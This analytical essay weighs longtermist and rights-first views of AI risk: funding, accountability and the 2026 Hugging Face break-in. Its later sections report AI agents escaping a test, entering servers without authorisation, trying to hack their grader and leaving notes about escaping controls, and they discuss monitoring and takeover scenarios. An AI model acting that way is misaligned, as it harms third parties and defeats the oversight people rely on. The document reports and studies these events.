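If there are 10^14 future lives, asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both save fewer lives per dollar than nets, and only AI safety saves more. But AI is the case for which Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence. They assume a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 percent, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, which is also fewer than nets. They consider that combination unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious, and they list the cost-effectiveness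 numbers among the weakest points of their case. Loi and colleagues are right here, because on the smaller population estimate the conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

Some European criticism of this arithmetic is mistaken. Longtermists already multiply the value of a predicted effect by the chance that it happens. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, claims that they refuse to discount the future and so neglect the chance that the effect never happens. It also claims that they overlook pandemics, which Greaves and MacAskill discuss at length.

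### The illusion of neutrality

Loi and colleagues argue that using expected-value calculations to prevent human extinction favours one moral view, though the policy can look morally neutral because almost everybody thinks extinction would be terrible. The method gives too little weight to things that are harder to count than lives, such as dignity. In an ethics based on rights, a right limits what anyone may do, so a state may not take welfare benefits from an innocent family merely because its fraud software saves a great deal of money overall. In an expected-value calculation, a large enough gain outweighs the injustice to that family.

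This describes the bare sum fairly, but Greaves and MacAskill add conditions before deriving a duty from it. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best available options when the stakes are very high, no serious moral limits stand in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They allow that torture might always be wrong. They also deny that long-term benefits could justify an atrocity such as the Reign of Terror, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit.

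Loi and colleagues anticipate this and answer that the theory still treats people as carriers of value instead of ends in themselves. Not all philosophers who study longtermism accept that high stakes create a duty. Andreas Mogensen argues against that inference in *Staking our future*.

The three conditions suit a donor choosing between charities better than they suit a government. A state that has wrongly accused thousands of parents owes them compensation, and it can't treat that debt as just one possible use of the money. But most public spending on AI safety would violate nobody's rights. The objection is strong when a government would have to neglect an obligation in order to fund AI safety, and much weaker when the money would otherwise go to, say, a new motorway.

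### When does longtermism change the answer?

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A will certainly save 1 million people. Policy B will reduce the risk of human extinction. The expected number of lives B saves is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of lives at stake.

| Reduction in risk from B | Lives counted | Expected lives saved by B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
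| One in a million | 10^14 future lives | 100 million | B |
| One in a million | 8 billion people alive now | 8,000 | A |
| One percentage point | 8 billion people alive now | 80 million | B |

If only people alive now count, B is better if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 8,000. If 10^14 future lives count, B is better if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 100 million. Longtermism therefore changes the choice only when the cut is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 8,000.

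Loi and colleagues' criticism is therefore strong against somebody who would give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny reduction in risk, but it doesn't work against somebody who thinks a policy could cut the risk by a whole percentage point, because that person can support the policy without any view about future generations. To resist B in that case, AlgorithmWatch would have to argue that the risk is smaller or that the policy wouldn't work.

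Shulman and Thornley make the same point about real policy, arguing that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They also agree with AlgorithmWatch about democracy. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk, a policy voters would reject. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Loi and colleagues would still object that this leaves out rights.

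A whole percentage point is a lot to expect from one policy, however. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess is that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by at least 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that would save on average 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. The same money spent on malaria nets would save 250,000 people. But rich countries routinely spend far more than $12,500 to prevent one death at home, so AI safety could save fewer lives per dollar than nets and still save more than much of what governments already fund. These comparisons depend on the guess of 1 in 100,000.

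### From rights violations to collapse

Loi and colleagues also challenge longtermists on longtermism's own terms. They argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, that eroded democracies may fail to coordinate, and that societies that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but concede that this would need empirical study.

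*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops a similar idea in more detail. A "decisive" risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040 after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

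Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the world recovered from the pandemic, so it is much better evidence that disruption can spread quickly than that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario shows how present harms could make a catastrophe worse, but not how likely that is. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and monitoring to find out.

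AlgorithmWatch's own chain has further problems. Calling it "about as plausible as misaligned AI" is a judgement of probability without frequencies, which Loi and colleagues criticise others for making. The chain's last step also assumes a separate existential threat that a divided world fails to handle. Misaligned AI could be that threat, in which case the chain is a reason to worry about both the division and misaligned AI. Longtermists haven't ignored politics, since Greaves and MacAskill discuss an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligence to make a regime permanent.

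The chain also fits poorly with a rights-first position, which holds that the Dutch benefits scandal was wrong whether or not it brought civilisation closer to collapse. The chain is most useful for persuading longtermists, who might support stronger courts and equality law for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh's practical proposal could suit both sides. Separate bodies would monitor particular sectors for accumulating harm and share their findings, while a central authority would supervise the most advanced AI.

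### Money and influence

Loi and colleagues claim that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because these ideas suit Silicon Valley. Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. They don't say what period it covers or compare it with anything. The Longterm Wiki describes the sum as a running total, about 12 percent of the funder's $2.8 billion in grants, but an automated check on the site could not confirm this.

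The figure is now out of date. The research organisation FAR.AI alone secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and other funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two companies going public. Anthropic went public in November 2026. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nobody knows yet how much of this money will go to AI safety.

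These ties support AlgorithmWatch's suspicion better than the $336 million does. If safety organisations depend on the share prices of AI companies, they have a reason to treat those companies leniently. The funders also worry about their exposure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the value of the leading laboratories fell by 80 percent.

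Financial dependence doesn't always keep an organization silent, though. Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. Coefficient Giving also doesn't act as if extinction overrides everything else. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has supported malaria nets for 15 years and has now promised them a share of the proceeds from its AI investments. That money helps people alive today, though not the victims of biased software.

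Loi and colleagues cite Max Katz as an example of influence in Washington. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed him with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access but not that it had influence, because Loi and colleagues don't say what Katz advised or what Heinrich did differently as a result.

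They also write that longtermist ideas align well with the current US administration, but this claim mixes up two opposing camps. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Funds that campaign for AI safety are among its opponents. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the safety funds had become a major force, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter. The same month, a US government body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including control over the models.

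A Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement will also spend $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Loi and colleagues were right that the movement had money and access, and it has more of both now. But the money behind Leading the Future is further evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't simply serve the AI industry.

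### The rights-first alternative

AlgorithmWatch wants policy to start from rights, democratic participation and evidence of what AI does to people. In *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), it collected recommendations from academics and civil society groups at a workshop it had co-organised that July. In the 2025 paper, Loi and colleagues say they are open to forecasts and other quantitative methods, provided that these don't obscure questions of justice and autonomy.

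They write that AlgorithmWatch investigates the effects of data centres on local communities, the conditions of workers who train AI, and discrimination by algorithms. It also tests chatbots. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that their safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. It also develops tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which organisations use to work out how a system could affect people's rights.

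The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to carry out such an assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. They must also say who will supervise it and how people can complain. Under such a rule, a welfare office planning a suspicion score would have to consider in advance how the score might affect disabled and unemployed people. But the office would be assessing itself, and the Act doesn't automatically stop it from going ahead if the assessment is unfavourable. AlgorithmWatch wants assessments to include a wide range of outside views and to state the limits of their own method, which would make a self-serving conclusion harder to defend.

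An assessment of this kind can find a biased score because the office knows whom it inspects and why. It is poorly suited to assessing loss of control, because a welfare office that buys access to a large model can't test whether the model would evade monitoring or resist being switched off. Only the developer, or an outside body with deep access, could do that. Loi and colleagues promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but none of the work they list would provide such a test.

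## Who is responsible if an AI system gets out of control?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped from an internal test of hacking skill and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) took part to find data that would raise their scores.

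In 2023 Spielkamp cited AI systems getting out of control as an example of an extremely unrealistic risk. In September 2026 he argued that OpenAI had failed to control its own product and that its staff should have to worry about prison.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Spielkamp was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) two days earlier. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them.

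Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable swarm of agents that is just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He doesn't propose a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check. The plan has three steps:

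1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because competitors face legal obstacles to coordinating.
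3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

### Spielkamp's reply

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei, and the German press took up the story. Spielkamp's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event", 2026) appeared on the news site netzpolitik.org on 14 September. He opens with a poem by Jakob van Hoddis from the time of the scare over Halley's comet, in which trains fall off bridges and most people have a cold. Spielkamp sees a similar scare about AI in the press, and admits that such a thrilling story is very hard to counter.

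Spielkamp takes the core of his argument from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who had just posted *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026) on her blog, *Thinking in Public*. Dignum argues that a system needs computing power, energy, money and access rights to hack, acquire resources or improve itself. People grant all of these, so an agent can do only what people or organisations have made possible. A company that deploys agents with broad permissions and no oversight has committed a "governance failure". Headlines about AI "taking control" shift attention from the company to something nobody can hold to account. She points out that the law can limit cars to 30 km/h outside a school even though engineers can build them to reach 300.

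Spielkamp translates "governance failure" into German as a failure of *Unternehmensführung*, or company management. This is narrower than Dignum's phrase, which could also cover governments that set no limits, and it leads directly to his conclusion that OpenAI should answer for the break-in.

Spielkamp concedes more about AI autonomy than he used to. In his earlier German article, he denied that a chess computer had any autonomy. He now writes that modern systems are far more than sorting algorithms and that autonomy is a matter of degree. He argues that current generative AI can act more autonomously than a pocket calculator and therefore clearly poses a higher risk of harm than, say, an AI weather model. He now mainly criticizes people who build a dangerous product and then describe the danger as if it were outside their control.

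### Access that nobody granted

Dignum claims both that people grant an agent its resources and that people have made possible whatever it does. The second claim is nearly always true, but people can make something possible without granting it, as when someone leaves a window open and a burglar climbs in. The first claim is false of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave its agents computing power and a task, but Hugging Face never gave them access to its servers. Amodei's botnet would be an even clearer exception, since it would run on computers whose owners never agreed to lend them.

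People can keep control of agents that use only what they are given by giving them less. That may not be enough if agents can also take what they need, even when it is obvious who should have been more careful. Spielkamp's view of who is to blame holds despite this objection, because OpenAI chose to run the test and, according to Constantin's account of the lawsuit, ran it without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking.

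Anthropic's own incidents fit the idea of a management failure even better. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the test wrongly and the connection was real. That error can be explained without attributing a will to the machine.

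But the same account shows how hard it has become for a company to supervise the systems it is responsible for. Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as serious as these.

Dignum gives two further reasons for calm. She says that reported cases of models scheming or resisting shutdown come from artificial tests that prompt the behaviour, and that the behaviour is a pattern in text, not a decision. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test, but the servers belonged to a real company, which had the same problem whether or not the agents decided anything. She also says that researchers have studied for three decades how to limit the behaviour of autonomous software. If their methods would have worked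 here, OpenAI was negligent not to use them. But a speed limit outside a school works because most drivers obey it, and Amodei wants extra time because developers can't yet rely on their models to obey limits.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Spielkamp compares responsibility for AI with responsibility for nuclear weapons, which can do irreparable damage. They depend on a complex system of mutual surveillance, or "intelligence", whose failures have several times brought humanity close to disaster. Yet nobody argued that the weapons had got out of control and were responsible. People tried, and are still trying, to create controls that would prevent a nuclear war.

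Six months earlier, a *Der Spiegel* cover story had used the same comparison as a warning, calling the rise of AI as dangerous as the invention of the atomic bomb. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin replied with *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), which anticipates much of Spielkamp's commentary. The reply argues that AI systems are "not a force of nature", that the people who develop and deploy them must answer for them, and that the apocalyptic story hides automated decisions in lending, hiring and public services.

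The comparison with nuclear weapons works for blame, but as a guide to policy it helps Amodei at least as much as Spielkamp. Nuclear controls were mostly preventive and included treaties, inspections, limits on who may hold the material, and locks on the weapons. No government relied on prosecuting officers after an accidental war. Amodei also proposes inspections and agreements between rivals for AI. The near misses happened even though everybody knew which governments were responsible for the weapons. Unlike warheads, the AI agents in OpenAI's test also looked for ways around their controls.

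Dignum argues that an AI system could help to start a nuclear war only if a government had connected it to the equipment that detects attacks or launches missiles, and no longer left the decision to a person. Governments choose whether to do that, and arms control bodies are already negotiating about it. Her argument is sound for systems that a state connects on purpose, but it doesn't cover a system that hacks into that equipment.

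### Prosecutors, attorneys general and courts

Spielkamp writes that the United States has some of the world's harshest computer crime laws, and that its governments have at times abused them to threaten activists with draconian sentences. He links to the case of Aaron Swartz, who faced decades in prison after downloading academic articles in bulk. Spielkamp argues that OpenAI should face similar investigations and threats of punishment, but apparently does not.

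Investigations had in fact begun. In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states instructed OpenAI not to destroy any records of the break-in, among them notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Four days before Spielkamp's commentary, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, followed with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

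None of these is a criminal prosecution, so Spielkamp was right on the narrower point. But a prosecution would be difficult, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Swartz meant to download the articles, but a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers, not just that they set up a test carelessly.

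Spielkamp's principle fits civil law better. In late September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in California. It is asking the court to bar OpenAI, including its agents, from entering computer systems without authorisation, and is not seeking damages. The complaint cites a California law, AB 316, which bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own. This makes Spielkamp's old objection to "the computer decided" a legal rule. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face isn't a party, and the non-profit bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it had to divert, so the case could fail without testing the principle.

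According to the complaint, lawmakers passed AB 316 after warnings that AI could act outside human control. If that is right, the kind of warning Spielkamp regards as a distraction from accountability helped produce a law on accountability. Hawley also cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry into OpenAI. On 30 September he chaired a hearing at which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave evidence on the incident (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The hearing's title began with "Rogue AI", language Dignum objects to, but the senators held it to examine what companies' agents had done.

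Liability encourages companies to take more care because they expect to pay for harm, but it has limits as a safeguard. The Hugging Face incident was a serious warning, yet it did so little economic damage that compensation might have cost OpenAI very little. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars could exceed what a company can pay, and no court can compensate the victims of an irreversible catastrophe. People who fear such a catastrophe therefore need rules that apply before the harm occurs, as AlgorithmWatch's impact assessments and Amodei's embedded evaluators would.

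### Were the warnings baseless?

AlgorithmWatch wrote in 2023 that warnings about language models ending humanity had no foundation. Amodei's view of the models of that time gives this some support. He thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because those models couldn't act coherently as agents, and he writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the signatories of the pause letter were worried about the models that would come next.

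The evidence on those later models is mixed. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough.

That reassurance weakens as models improve. In November METR reviewed another section of the same report, on the risks of AI that does AI research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. If models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, safeguards have to improve at least as fast as the models, and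 Amodei says progress has sped up sharply since the summer.

Worries about losing control of AI systems can no longer be called "devoid of any foundation", though none of this shows that AI is likely to kill everyone. Dignum's complaint that percentages for extinction are personal beliefs applies to the estimate from Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance above 10 percent within a decade (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

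The terms of METR's work also give Spielkamp's side a reason for distrust, because outsiders learn how dangerous the models are largely on conditions that the companies set. The October reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR saw far more, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public.

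### Is it marketing?

Spielkamp reduces the executives' message to a boast that their products are so powerful that they have trouble controlling them. He adds that venture capitalists and stock traders cheer the executives on. O'Connell (2026) likewise argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic talk feeds the hype and helps the industry attract investment. In Germany, Lagozinski (2026) reported in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* that experts doubted the companies' motives were altruistic.

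Spielkamp also quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who asks whether the warnings are hype, "doom marketing", a response to a real threat to infrastructure, or a sign that AI companies have too much power, and answers yes to all of these.

The timing does invite suspicion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, spoke of a potential market of $30 trillion, and was ahead of OpenAI. A slowdown that binds every developer can benefit the one in the lead, and Amodei writes that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The suspicion that he wants to protect Anthropic's lead is more plausible than the suspicion that he made up the danger to impress investors.

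Employees' statements fit the marketing explanation poorly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Franzen, Hubinger's estimate followed soon afterwards, from inside the company. Dignum notes in *Thinking in Public* that by the end of July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the pace of development. Chief executives signed it too, so it is weaker evidence against the marketing explanation than Coxon's resignation. A company gains little when a researcher leaves and publicly calls it irresponsible. Employees can be sincere and mistaken, and many of them may own shares. Their fears are good evidence that executives didn't invent the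 danger for advertising, but weak evidence of how large it is.

Warnings also create a legal risk that ordinary advertising doesn't. A chief executive who writes that AI agents could soon take over the internet can hardly claim in court later that nobody foresaw it.

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf's position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice". Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, which makes it hard to accuse him of technological determinism. He and Spielkamp now agree that AI is not a natural event. But Spielkamp would start by penalising companies whose agents break into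 somebody else's servers, and the three steps of Amodei's September plan include no such penalty.
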